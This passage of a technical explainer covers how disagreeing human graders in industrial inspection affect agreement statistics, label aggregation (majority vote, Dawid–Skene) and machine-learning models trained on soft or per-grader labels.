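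Kappa also depends on the share of parts that are bad. In the test, three in ten parts were bad, and 25 of Bob's 28 rejections were correct. If Bob moved to a line where one part in a hundred is bad and made errors at the same rates, only about 16 percent of his rejections would be correct. His kappa against the reference would fall from 0.87, which is excellent by the manual's rule of thumb, to 0.27, which is poor.

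### Where the reference comes from

Calculating miss rates and false alarm rates means assuming that every part has one correct verdict and that the reference records it. This is reasonable for Bob's parts, because the gauge measures the dimension that the specification limits. A firm can also plant defects itself, so that it knows where they are and nobody can dispute the score. Franceschini and colleagues describe a small Italian maker of luxury clothing that did this with a bomber jacket, a trench coat, a windbreaker and a peacoat. Seven inspectors had ten minutes with each garment, and the two who found fewer than 70 percent of the defects had to take further training. But planted defects mainly test whether a grader finds and recognizes known faults, whereas most contested items involve a mark that everybody can see.

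One or more experts usually decide whether a scratch on a painted panel counts as a defect, and their verdict is the reference. The miss rate, like the detection rate in signal detection theory, therefore depends on whose standard was used to sort the panels.

*Measurement system analysis for binary tests* (2016), a doctoral thesis from the University of Amsterdam, divides a grader's errors into a random part and a systematic part. Without a reference, repeated verdicts reveal only the random part, which shows up as inconsistency. The paint-line grader with the 8 mm limit, for example, passes a 6 mm scratch every time, and more repetitions won't show whether that is an error. The thesis includes a proof that analysts can estimate escape and false reject rates without a reference only under unrealistically strict assumptions, and simulations in which small departures from those assumptions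 led to large biases.

One such assumption is that every bad part is equally likely to slip through. The simplest *latent class models* make this assumption. Latent class models treat the true state of each part as unknown and infer the error rates from the pattern of repeated verdicts. The simplest form needs at least three verdicts on each part. Danila, MacKay and Steiner (2014), in *Discussion of “The Statistical Evaluation of Categorical Measurements”*, object that a long, deep scratch is much easier to reject than a barely visible one, and that the product's color also affects the result. Their own model lets the error rate vary from part to part and needs five verdicts. They warn that such models can still be badly wrong if the error rates don't vary in the way assumed. Checking a random selection of the parts against a trusted reference makes the estimates much more robust.

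### Severity and borderline parts

The paper that Danila and colleagues were discussing offers another way to deal with parts that differ in difficulty. De Mast, Akkerhuis and Erdmann (2014), in *The Statistical Evaluation of Categorical Measurements*, argue that categories such as pass and fail look simple but stand for something much more complex. In their model, each part has properties that the test doesn't measure directly, such as the width and depth of a scratch, and these determine its chance of rejection. With a single property, which we can call severity and write as *x*, each grader has a curve that rises from near 0 for trivial marks to near 1 for flagrant ones. A convenient shape for grader *j* is

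$$q_j(x)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-m_j}{s_j}\right)$$

where Φ is the bell-curve function used earlier for signal detection theory. The grader rejects a part of severity *m_j* half the time, so *m_j* is the grader's working standard. The other number, *s_j*, measures how much the grader wavers around it. Two graders who judge independently agree on a part with probability

$$q_1q_2+(1-q_1)(1-q_2).$$

If the two paint-line graders with limits of 4 and 5 mm each waver a little, with an *s* of 0.5 mm, the first rejects a 4.5 mm scratch 84 percent of the time and the second rejects it 16 percent of the time. They agree on that scratch only 27 percent of the time, although each would repeat their own verdict 73 percent of the time if shown the scratch again. On scratches of 2 mm or 8 mm they almost always agree.

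If the same two graders inspect 100 panels, of which ten have 4.5 mm scratches and the rest are clear-cut, they will agree about 93 percent of the time. If 50 of the panels have such scratches, they will agree about 63 percent of the time. Whoever chooses the panels can therefore make the graders look reliable or unreliable. An agreement figure means little unless the analyst also reports how many borderline parts were in the sample.

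A representative sample would solve the problem, but *Measurement system analysis for binary inspection* (2011) points out that it is generally unclear how to obtain one. A random sample from a good production line may contain hardly any bad parts and few borderline ones. AIAG's manual suggests adding borderline parts on purpose, which gives the graders a harder test but makes the result a poor estimate of their performance on the line. Danila and colleagues propose taking extra parts from those the inspection has already rejected, then using the line's past pass rate to correct for the unusual mix. *The Statistical Evaluation of a Binary Test Based on Combined Samples* (2016) likewise proposes drawing parts from several sources and fitting a severity model to the results.

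The curves are more useful than a single agreement figure because they distinguish a strict grader from an inconsistent one and can predict agreement for any mix of parts. The Knapp method for injectable medicines also starts from how often graders reject each item. The curves require a good measure of severity, and some inspections include items with no defect to measure. *Assessment of binary inspection with a hybrid measurand* (2012) deals with laptop screens, which may have no scratch or a scratch of some size. A curve makes sense for the scratched screens, but the clean ones need a separate false reject rate.

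The weld study by Xia and colleagues shows that two cracks of the same depth, and so equally severe by that measure, can differ greatly in how hard they are to detect. They simulated X-ray images of a weld containing 105 cracks, with up to three in each image, and five inspectors viewed the images twice, about a week apart. Their model of the depth at which an inspector can just detect a crack has separate terms for the crack's difficulty, the inspector's skill, any special difficulty that inspector has with that crack, and random variation between viewings. Differences between cracks were the largest source of variation, although the inspectors also differed appreciably. A crack in a thick part of the weld has little contrast, and an uneven surface can camouflage it.

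Xia and colleagues also had to repeat the viewing with controlled display settings, because the inspectors missed far more cracks when they adjusted the gray scale themselves. The published results come from the controlled sessions, so they probably overstate how well inspectors do when they choose their own settings. The researchers knew where every crack was because the cracks were simulated, but they didn't ask the inspectors which ones were bad enough to reject.

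### Five inspectors and twelve garments

In *acceptance sampling*, an inspector checks a few items from a delivery, and the buyer refuses the whole delivery if more than a set number are defective. Standard sampling plans, such as those in the international standard ISO 2859-1, generally assume a single inspector who makes no mistakes. At the Italian clothing maker, where a garment can cost tens of thousands of euros, several inspectors examine the same sample without seeing one another's verdicts.

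Franceschini and colleagues collected seven real lots from this firm over two months. One lot had 12 garments, and five inspectors examined three of them. The plan allowed one defective garment in the sample.

| Inspector | Garment 1 | Garment 2 | Garment 3 | Verdict on the lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| 2 | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| 3 | fail | pass | pass | pass |
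| 4 | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| 5 | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Majority | fail | fail | fail | pass |

If each inspector applies the sampling plan and they then vote on the lot, it passes by three votes to two. If they vote on each garment first and then apply the same plan, all three garments fail by three votes to two, and the lot is rejected. The two procedures differ only in the order of the steps.

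Franceschini and colleagues tried six methods used in the trade for combining the verdicts. This lot passed under two of them and failed under four. The six methods gave the same result for only one of the seven lots. Three lots, including this one, passed under some methods and failed under others, and the other three either failed or tied, depending on the method. The researchers selected the lots as illustrations, so these numbers aren't an estimate of how often such conflicts occur.

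They propose Gwet's coefficient as a warning, and advise firms to investigate before deciding on a lot if it is below about 0.4. It was 0.74 for the lot on which all six methods agreed and between −1.00 and 0.33 for the others. But whether a lot triggers the warning depends on which statistic is used. In the undisputed lot, two of five inspectors rejected one garment and everyone passed the other two. Fleiss' kappa for those verdicts is only 0.13, because nearly all of them were passes, so a firm that used it with the same cutoff would have delayed a lot that every method accepted. Gwet's coefficient works better here, although three garments give only a very rough value for either statistic.

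*Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors* (Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini, 2025) compares ways of combining inspectors' verdicts by calculating how the chance of accepting a lot changes with its share of defective items, given each inspector's error rates. Majority voting worked well even when inspectors made many errors, while requiring unanimity was far too severe unless errors were very rare. For example, if each of five inspectors independently rejects 10 percent of good garments, a rule that everyone must pass a garment rejects 41 percent of the good ones, while a majority rule rejects fewer than 1 percent. However, the majority rule lets more defects through. If each inspector misses 20 percent of defective garments, a majority passes about 6 percent of them, while unanimity passes almost none.

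These calculations assume that each garment is either good or defective, and that an inspector who judges it otherwise has made an error. In the lot of 12, inspectors 4 and 5 rejected every garment they saw. They may have been careless, or they may have applied the designer's standard more faithfully than the other three inspectors. Franceschini and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, that the inspectors re-examine the disputed garments together, which would at least show whether inspectors 4 and 5 had seen something the others missed.

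## What happens when the verdicts are combined into one label?

At the Italian clothing firm, a lot could pass or fail depending on whether the inspectors voted on garments or on the whole lot. Engineers who train a machine face a similar choice with every photograph, because the usual training methods expect one verdict per image. An *aggregated label* is the single verdict that results from combining several graders' verdicts. (Engineers can also keep the split itself, as a *soft label* such as "60 percent reject".)

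### The limit that a vote produces

Suppose the five paint-line graders all see the same scratch and judge it only by length, with limits of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 mm. Each grader rejects the scratch if it reaches their limit. If a panel needs *r* rejections to be labeled defective, the combined limit is the *r*th lowest of the five. A majority vote needs three rejections, so its limit is the middle grader's 4 mm. If one rejection is enough, the limit is the strictest grader's 2 mm, and if all five must reject, it is the most lenient grader's 8 mm.

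The majority vote doesn't depend on the manual. If the contract with the buyer sets the limit at 3 mm, the majority will still pass a 3.5 mm scratch every time, and so will a majority of fifty graders who learned the job from the same colleagues. Voting can correct random mistakes, but the three graders who pass this scratch do so consistently because their limits are all above 3.5 mm.

A majority vote has the advantage that one extreme grader can't move it. If the most lenient grader's limit rose from 8 to 13 mm, the average of the five limits would rise from 4.4 to 5.4 mm, but the middle limit, which decides the majority vote, would stay at 4 mm. For tests of beef-grading machines, regulators in the European Union chose a jury's median, while those in the United States chose the mean of experts' scores.

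The label also depends on which graders are chosen. Suppose three of the five label each panel, depending on who is free. Of the ten possible trios, three have a middle limit of 3 mm, four have 4 mm and three have 5 mm. A 4.5 mm scratch is then defective for seven trios and acceptable for the other three, so identical scratches can get different labels even though each grader always applies the same limit.

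When graders attend to different things, the majority label can follow a rule that none of them uses. Suppose one grader rejects long scratches, another rejects deep ones, and a third rejects any scratch near an edge. The majority then rejects only scratches that have at least two of these faults.

Rules that let one rejection decide are common where missing a defect is dangerous. Under such a rule, adding graders can only make the standard stricter. *Synergistic Perception and Generative Recomposition*, a 2026 paper on building inspection, describes a dataset for which several crack-finding models outlined cracks in the same photographs. The team kept every pixel that any model had marked, so as not to lose fine cracks, and two civil engineering experts then refined the outlines. In *AGIDefect-4K* (2026), a dataset of flaws in AI-generated images, at least three annotators outline the flaws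 and rate each image. The dataset combines all the outlines that pass a check but averages the ratings, so the annotator who marks the most has the greatest influence on where the flaws are, while all annotators have an equal say in how bad the image is.

A firm may prefer to have two graders label each panel and a senior grader decide the panels on which they disagree. This gives the senior grader less power than it might seem. If the first two have limits of 4 and 5 mm and the senior grader has a limit of 2 mm, the senior grader sees only scratches from 4 mm to just under 5 mm and rejects them all. The resulting limit is 4 mm, as it would be under a majority vote of the three. The senior grader never sees the 3 mm scratches that the other two passed, so to enforce the 2 mm limit, the firm would have to send the senior grader some of the panels on which the first two agreed.

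### Weighting graders by their error rates

Majority vote counts a careless grader as much as a careful one. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), two statisticians proposed a way to weight them when nobody knows the right answers. Their problem was compiling patients' records from observers who make mistakes, and their method is still a standard one for combining labels. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of videos labeled for how engaged the viewers look, sets it out in four steps, which for painted panels are:

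1. Give each panel an initial label, such as the majority verdict.
2. Treat these labels as correct, and work out how often each grader rejects good panels and passes defective ones.
3. Use these error rates to work out again how likely each panel is to be defective.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results settle.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formulas for any number of categories. With only pass and reject, the third step comes down to

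$$\frac{\Pr(\text{defective})}{\Pr(\text{good})}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\prod_{j}\frac{\Pr(\text{verdict of grader } j\mid\text{defective})}{\Pr(\text{verdict of grader } j\mid\text{good})}$$

where *π* is now the estimated share of defective panels. A rejection by a grader who is right 95 percent of the time multiplies the odds of a defect by 0.95/0.05, or 19. A rejection by one who is right 60 percent of the time multiplies them by only 1.5.

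If two careful graders of the first kind reject a panel and three careless graders of the second kind pass it, the majority verdict is a pass. But suppose half the panels are defective and each grader is as likely to pass a defective panel as to reject a good one. With the graders' true error rates, the formula then gives odds of about 107 to 1 that the panel is defective.

The algorithm has to estimate those rates, starting from labels that the careless graders helped to choose. The table gives the expected results over many panels if each probability is rounded to the more likely verdict.

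| | True accuracy | Agreement with the majority labels | Agreement with the labels after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each careful grader | 95% | 89% | 95% |
| Each careless grader | 60% | 67% | 61% |
| Labels that are correct | – | 91% | 96% |

Judging graders against the majority labels overestimates the accuracy of the careless graders and slightly underestimates that of the careful ones, but it ranks the two groups correctly. This ranking is enough for the two careful graders to outvote the other three in a weighted vote whenever the two agree, and one round of relabeling removes more than half of the errors.

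A simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) produced gains of similar size. With three to seven annotators per item, some of them adversarial, Dawid–Skene beat majority vote by six to seven percentage points. The gain fell to about three points without the adversaries and rose to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, as inspectors usually do. A simpler scheme, which gave each annotator a single weight based on how often they agreed with the consensus, barely improved on majority vote. With three annotators, even the adversarial ones got close to the maximum weight, probably because each annotator's own vote made up a third of the consensus.

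### A strict contract among lenient graders

In that simulation, each item had a true label and each annotator made mistakes independently. In the earlier example, five graders use different limits. If the contract sets the limit at 2 mm, only the strictest grader applies it correctly. If the five inspect nine panels, with scratches from 1 to 9 mm long in 1 mm steps, the majority labels the three shortest scratches good and the other six defective. Dawid–Skene starts from these majority labels to estimate the graders' error rates.

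| Grader's limit | Estimated false rejects | Estimated misses | Actual misses under the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 2 of 3 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 8 |
| 3 mm | 1 of 3 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 8 |
| 4 mm | 0 of 3 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 8 |
| 5 mm | 0 of 3 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 8 |
| 8 mm | 0 of 3 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 8 |

The grader with the 4 mm limit appears perfect, so the algorithm treats that grader's verdicts as always correct, reproduces the majority labels and stops. It estimates that the only grader who follows the contract rejects two-thirds of all good panels. A manager who used these estimates to decide who needed retraining would wrongly start with that grader.

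If the algorithm started from any other grader's verdicts, it would stop at that grader's limit instead. The likelihood, which the algorithm uses to measure fit, is higher at 4 mm than at the other four limits, but that reflects how the graders' limits and the scratches happen to be spread. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls the method "a popularity contest for labels", which is fair when the graders differ in this way.

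The assumption responsible is *conditional independence*, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls the key assumption of the model. It means that once we know an item's true label, one grader's verdict gives us no further information about another's. This holds for graders who make random mistakes, but not for the five on the paint line, because they are all responding to the same scratch length. If the 4 mm grader passes a panel that we know is defective under the contract, we can still infer that the scratch is short and that the 5 and 8 mm graders must have passed it too. The algorithm counts these three passes as separate pieces of evidence that the panel is good.

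Medical statisticians noticed the same problem in diagnostic tests. Torrance (1994) found that when some observers tend to make the same errors, models of this kind usually underestimate those observers' error rates and overestimate the error rates of observers who judge independently.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used nine language models as judges on four sets of questions about text. In three of the sets, the most popular answer among 100 people counted as correct. Dawid–Skene scored 70.7, 77.6, 89.5 and 92.7 percent, and majority vote scored 72.0, 77.7, 88.7 and 92.7. All nine judges were wrong about 51 items in the first set, so no weighting of their votes could have recovered the correct answers. But on 22 of those items, fewer than half of the people had chosen the "correct" answer, so humans disagreed about some of them too.

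*STABLEVAL* (2026) reports simulations that mixed strict and lenient annotators, in which Dawid–Skene stayed fairly accurate while majority vote became worse and less stable. In these simulations, each item has a true label before anyone votes. If the annotators' errors are independent, Dawid–Skene can estimate each annotator's tendency and correct for it. It has more trouble when most graders lean the same way on the same items.

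Newer models relax other assumptions. *AGORA* (2026) points out that Dawid–Skene fits the wrong kind of model when quality is continuous, as scratch length is. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, allow some items to be harder than others. In a related model called GLAD, a grader of ability *α* labels an item of easiness *β* correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\beta}}.$$

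This can account for graders who make mistakes on faint marks. But the probability is above one-half for any positive *α* and *β*, so a competent grader is always more likely to be right than wrong on such an item. That doesn't describe four competent graders who pass a 2 mm scratch every time, contrary to the contract.

A little outside information helps much more. Suppose the buyer rules that the panel with the 2 mm scratch is defective, and the algorithm keeps that label fixed and starts from the majority labels for the rest. Its estimate of how often the lenient graders miss defects is now higher. The probability it assigns to the 3 mm panel also being defective is 26 percent after one round, then 44, 60 and 75 percent, and it continues toward 100, at which point the labels match the contract. Rounding each probability to the more likely verdict after the first round would have prevented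 this rise. Nine tidy panels are an easy case, and a real plant would need more than one ruling, especially on scratches near the limit.

### Talking it over and rewriting the standard

Graders can also discuss contested items until they agree, or ask someone to clarify the standard. Klein recommends that experienced factory inspectors label examples, calibrate their judgments together, and agree on rules for severity, product zones and borderline cases. Klein also recommends using majority agreement as a baseline and sending difficult cases to technical review. The machine can then be "a consistent arbiter" across sites.

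The best argument for this is that some disagreement comes from faulty instructions. In the infrastructure photographs that Farronato and colleagues collected, annotators outline a single crack as a thin line but fill in the whole area of a network of cracks, as standard inspection practice requires. Two careful people who hadn't been told this could draw very different outlines of the same damage, and a sentence in the guidelines would help more than any vote between them. Farronato and colleagues wrote separate guidelines for different cameras and types of structure, and had annotators try out 10 to 50 images from each new type of batch before starting on the rest. They had found majority voting among non-experts unworkable, since pooling the votes of several people who can't tell a crack from a shadow is no substitute for asking someone who can.

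New limit samples work the same way. If the buyer and the producer agree that a 3 mm scratch in a photograph is the shortest that fails, all five graders can compare panels with the photograph, whatever their old habits. Somebody then has to recheck the old labels. Otherwise the model will train on 3.5 mm scratches labeled good before the change and defective after it.

Graders can also reach agreement in a discussion without resolving their differences. Junior graders may defer to the supervisor, and the consensus then reflects only the supervisor's standard. A firm can check for this by recording each grader's verdict before the discussion and testing the graders separately on similar panels a few weeks later. If they go back to their old limits, the discussion didn't persuade them.

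*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) describes work in which annotators explain their labels and then judge in a second round whether the labels are valid. This can distinguish a mistake, which a grader will take back, from a judgment the grader will defend. It also describes a circular argument to avoid, in which people take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective and then use its subjectivity to explain the disagreement.

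Another way to reach agreement is to delete the disputed cases, as ZF did when it kept only the clutch-spring patches on which all the experts agreed. On the paint line, the same rule would remove every scratch from 2 mm to just under 8 mm. The graders would agree on every remaining label, but the model would have no examples to show where the limit lies. If it set its boundary halfway across the gap, it would reject scratches of 5 mm or longer, and people might assume that someone had chosen that limit when nobody had.

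### How labels change the trained model

The clearest experiment would train the same model several times on the same photographs, each time with labels from a different source (a majority vote, the strictest grader or a senior expert), and compare the limits it learned. Studies of defect images have mostly varied other factors, such as how carefully the images were labeled or how expert the labelers were. *Deep Learning for Crack Detection*, a 2025 review, lists differing ideas of what counts as a crack and how severe it is among the sources of label noise.

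In *Deep learning-powered visual inspection for metal surfaces*, Dubey, Miller and colleagues (2024) examined GC10-DET, a public collection of photographs of metal defects. They found that drawing a precise box around each small defect, instead of inconsistently grouping several in one box, raised a detector's average precision by 12 to 26 percent, depending on the type of defect. The gain didn't require anyone to change their view of what counts as a defect. Average precision reflects missed defects and false alarms, but also how closely the detector's boxes match the annotators', so scores from before and after a firm changes its rule for drawing boxes aren't directly comparable.

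Bilal, Podishetti and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Annotation Quality on Wear Semantic Segmentation by CNN*, came closer to the ideal experiment by training separate models on three people's labels. The annotators marked normal wear and abnormal wear (wear with fractures) on photographs of milling tools. The first had more than 20 years' experience, the second had two, and the third was new to the field. The scores below are for a tool coated with titanium nitride. They measure the overlap between the model's outlines and the reference outlines, where 1 is a perfect match.

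| Source of the training labels | Abnormal wear | Normal wear |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20 years' experience | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 2 years' experience | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Newcomer | 0.75 | 0.57 |

Bilal and colleagues conclude that expertise is crucial. The veteran's model performed best, but the newcomer's beat that of the annotator with two years' experience on normal wear. The three annotators also followed different instructions, so expertise wasn't the only difference between them. And if each model was tested on its own annotator's labels, as the design suggests, a high score means that the annotator was consistent, which is possible even with an unusual standard. In one image, the reference label wrongly marked abnormal wear as normal, and each annotator's best model got it right. The guidelines excluded ambiguous wear, so the experiment can't show how the three standards differed on the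 most contested marks.

More recent work has tried using the models themselves to find doubtful labels. Szklarzewski and colleagues trained 19 detectors on photographs of reflective metal parts that inspectors had passed. They removed every training image that six or more detectors flagged as anomalous and retrained the detectors. The scores here are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives good and defective parts equal weight. The second and third groups of photographs differ in color.

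| Detector | Second group, before → after | Third group, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.50 → 0.76 | 0.82 → 0.72 |
| Reverse Distillation | 0.58 → 0.78 | 0.80 → 0.78 |
| DRAEM | 0.66 → 0.85 | 0.69 → 0.36 |
| Dinomaly | 0.71 → 0.74 | 0.74 → 0.85 |

The same deletion rule nearly halved DRAEM's score on one group of photographs and raised it by almost a third on the other. One test set had only 10 defective images and the other had 21, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Szklarzewski and colleagues advise having an expert review flagged images rather than removing them all. A flagged image may reflect an inspector's mistake, but it may also show an unusual part that the inspector was right to pass. A detector trained without such parts is likely to reject them later.

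Random errors do much less damage. *Unification of Closed-Open Industrial Detection Scenarios* (2026), which introduces a very large collection of defect images, reports that randomly changing 5 percent of the training labels lowered average precision by only 0.006. *Handling noisy annotations in deep supervised learning* (Lemghari, Le-Hégarat and colleagues, 2023) describes a method designed for industrial inspection that copes with 40 percent wrong labels. In tests with artificially added errors, it reached 96 percent accuracy on handwritten digits and 88 percent on small pictures of everyday objects.

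Contested items produce systematic errors. Suppose the contract limit is 3 mm, the majority's limit is 4 mm, and 5 percent of the training panels have scratches between the two. The majority labels all of those panels good, so the error rate is again 5 percent. Because every error is a 3 to 4 mm scratch labeled good, more photographs won't average the errors out. A model that learns these labels perfectly will pass every such scratch, and it will get a perfect score if the same graders label the test panels.

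## Can the model keep the disagreement and still decide?

Three of the five paint-line graders reject a 4.5 mm scratch and all five reject a 9 mm one, but the majority label is "defective" for both. A soft label keeps the difference by recording the share of graders who reject each scratch, 60 percent for the shorter and 100 percent for the longer. A model can train on these labels with almost no change to the usual method. But each panel must still pass or fail, so somebody has to turn the predicted split into a verdict.

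### Training on the split

Call the share of graders who reject a panel *s* and the model's output for that panel *ŝ*. Training adjusts the model to reduce the *cross-entropy loss*:

$$L=-s\ln\hat s-(1-s)\ln(1-\hat s)$$

With a majority label, *s* is either 0 or 1, and the loss keeps falling as the output approaches *s*. With a soft label of 0.6, the loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the output is also 0.6. It rises to 0.98 for an output of 0.9 and to 1.85 for an output of 0.99, so training discourages certainty about panels on which graders disagree. The excess over the minimum (0.31 for an output of 0.9) is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, a common measure of how far a predicted split is from the real one. For more than two verdicts, such as beef grades, the loss has one term per verdict.

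After this training, an output of 0.6 is an estimate that 60 percent of these graders would reject the panel. That differs from a 60 percent chance that the majority would reject it, since the majority always rejects 4.5 mm scratches. A standard calibration test compares outputs with majority labels, so it would show the model as underconfident.

Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, found this conflict using comments that three to five people had labeled for emotion. Their method came closest to the annotators' split, but its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.193, compared with 0.061 for a plain model trained on majority labels. Rescaling the outputs after training moved calibration to the annotators' split and calibration to accuracy in opposite directions. With the three standard methods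 in the comparison, models trained on soft labels matched the annotators' split slightly less closely than models trained on majority labels.

Adding graders doesn't make majority labels reflect uncertainty any better. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) predicts that a model trained on majority votes becomes less well calibrated as the number of graders grows. Suppose 60 percent of a large pool of graders would reject a certain kind of scratch. If randomly chosen graders vote on each scratch of this kind, the majority rejects it 68 percent of the time with five graders and 98 percent of the time with 101. A model that learns from the 101-grader labels will output 0.98 for a scratch that 40 percent of graders would pass.

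### One grader per panel

Few factories collect five verdicts on every part. Most record one, from whoever was at the station. Training on these single verdicts has the same target as training on soft labels, provided that parts are assigned to graders at random.

If a randomly chosen grader rejects the panel with probability *s*, the loss is −ln *ŝ* with probability *s* and −ln(1 − *ŝ*) otherwise, so the average loss is the soft-label loss above. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove this for any number of categories in *Same Target, Different Basins*. Their method draws one recorded verdict per image before each pass through the training data.

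A production record differs in that each panel's single verdict never changes, so the model has to learn the split from many similar panels. Among 100 panels with 4.5 mm scratches, about 60 will carry a "reject", give or take five. A model with enough capacity can instead memorize which individual panels failed. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's results suggest this is a real danger. When they kept each drawn verdict for 5, 10 or 50 passes instead of one, the loss on new images rose from 0.503 to 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669. Their training runs lasted 200 passes, so even the 50-pass case refreshed the labels several times. A factory with a single verdict per part needs many parts and should stop training before the model starts to memorize individual verdicts.

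When panels are assigned at random, graders who handle more panels also have more influence on the rejection rate. If the grader with the 8 mm limit handles half of all panels and the other four handle an eighth each, the record will show rejections for 37.5 percent of 4.5 mm scratches, although three of the five graders reject them. An engineer who knows which grader judged each panel can correct this by giving less weight to the busy grader's verdicts.

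A record is harder to repair when each shift or site sees different parts. Suppose the strictest grader works nights, when the line paints dark panels, and the most lenient works days, when it paints white ones. A 5 mm scratch then fails on every dark panel and passes on every white one. The model will learn that color matters, and it will get a perfect score on test panels from the same record. Nothing in the data shows whether the night grader is stricter or scratches are worse on dark paint.

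Even if two sites make identical parts, a difference in lighting may be enough for the model to tell their photographs apart and learn a separate limit for each site. Sending hard cases to a senior grader has a similar effect, because those cases are then labeled only by that grader's standard. One remedy is for each site to grade a random sample of the other's panels, using the same photographs.

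Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also shuffled the vote distributions among the images, which broke the link between labels and images but left the overall amount of disagreement unchanged. Accuracy fell to 12 percent on a task with ten categories. A plant's labels are unlikely to be that badly scrambled, but the result shows that a record with a realistic overall rejection rate can still be useless for training.

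### What soft labels improve

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained matched pairs of models on three collections that have several human verdicts per item. One model in each pair learned from the full split of verdicts and the other from the majority label. They kept the image and text encoders fixed and trained only a small classifier on top, ten times for each setting. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority label.

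| Collection | Items | Verdicts per item | KL, majority → soft | Accuracy, majority → soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous photographs (CIFAR-10H) | 1,103 | 50 | 0.596 → 0.406 | 78.5% → 78.1% |
| Pairs of sentences (ChaosNLI) | 3,113 | 100 | 0.367 → 0.319 | 51.8% → 55.3% |
| Politeness of texts (POPQUORN) | 3,700 | 6.7 | 0.430 → 0.361 | 52.0% → 52.0% |

Singh and colleagues report an average KL reduction of 32 percent, but the reductions in the table are 32, 13 and 16 percent, which average about 20. Some reduction is expected because KL measures distance from the split, and only one model in each pair was trained on the split. Accuracy is a more neutral test, and it improved on one of the three collections.

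They also checked whether the models were less certain about the items people disagreed on. The correlation between human and model uncertainty rose from 0.13 to 0.28 for the sentence pairs and from 0.35 to 0.49 for the photographs. These are large relative gains, but a correlation of 0.28 would be a weak basis for deciding which parts a person should inspect.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained a network from scratch on all 10,000 photographs in CIFAR-10H, which show animals and vehicles. Loss, measured against the full split of human votes, was 0.728 with majority labels, 0.510 with soft labels and 0.505 with one human verdict drawn at random on each training pass. Accuracy was 85.7, 86.9 and 87.0 percent, respectively. When they simulated having only 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per image, drawing single verdicts always gave a lower loss than soft labels, for example 0.560 against 0.586 with five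 votes. With five runs per setting, however, none of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

A possible reason is that five votes give only a rough estimate of what a large population thinks. If 60 percent of people would give a certain answer, three out of five random people will give it only 35 percent of the time, and all five will give it 8 percent of the time. A soft label treats whichever result occurs as the exact share of the population. The paint line is different if only its five graders' opinions matter, because they are then the whole population.

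Collecting more verdicts can also improve a model by correcting wrong labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated this effect from the effect of soft labels. They recruited 480 people to relabel handwritten and computer-generated digits, with about six people per image. For about 3 percent of the handwritten digits, the new majority differed from the original label. They compared soft labels with the new majority labels, which agree on the most popular answer. On the handwritten digits that people disagreed about, soft labels raised accuracy by between 1 and 4 percentage points, depending on the network. Pavlovic and colleagues consider better calibration on difficult images the larger benefit.

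Nearly all of this evidence comes from everyday images and text, such as blurry animals that may or may not be cats and sentences that may or may not be polite. A few applications are closer to inspection. For *Uncovering Anomalous Events for Marine Environmental Monitoring via Visual Anomaly Detection* (2025), 16 people marked the start and end of unusual events in 25 underwater videos, and each frame's soft label is the share of people who marked it as part of an event. But factory graders may disagree for different reasons than an online crowd does. People in a crowd may be partly guessing about a blurry photograph, whereas the five paint-line graders would each give the same verdict tomorrow. No comparison here tests whether soft labels can recover the graders' separate limits when those limits are stable but conflict.

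### Predicting each grader separately

A soft label of 60 percent doesn't show which three graders rejected the panel, so it is of little use if the buyer trusts only two of the graders. An engineer can instead train a model to predict each grader's verdict, provided the production record includes the grader's name or number. The severity curves used earlier to measure agreement are a simple version of this model, with one limit and one amount of wavering per grader.

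The best-known large version is *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), which used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. When the ratings were reduced to toxic or not toxic, two people rating the same comment disagreed 36 percent of the time. The system combines a language model with the kind of software that recommends films. It learns how the comment, the individual annotator and the groups the annotator belongs to interact, so it can predict how a particular person would rate a comment that nobody has rated.

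The user then specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws many juries with that makeup, predicts each juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median of those averages. It can also find the smallest change to the jury's makeup that would reverse the outcome.

Jury learning's predictions for individual annotators were off by an average of 0.61 on a scale of 0 to 4, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that gives everybody the same answer. A version given only the annotators' groups was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about individuals. The standard model was also less accurate for some groups than others, with an average error of 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.87 for white annotators. With jury learning, the errors were 0.65 and 0.60.

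Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries, and could analyze the choices of 16. The proportion of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original pool of annotators, and the juries changed the verdict on 14 percent of comments.

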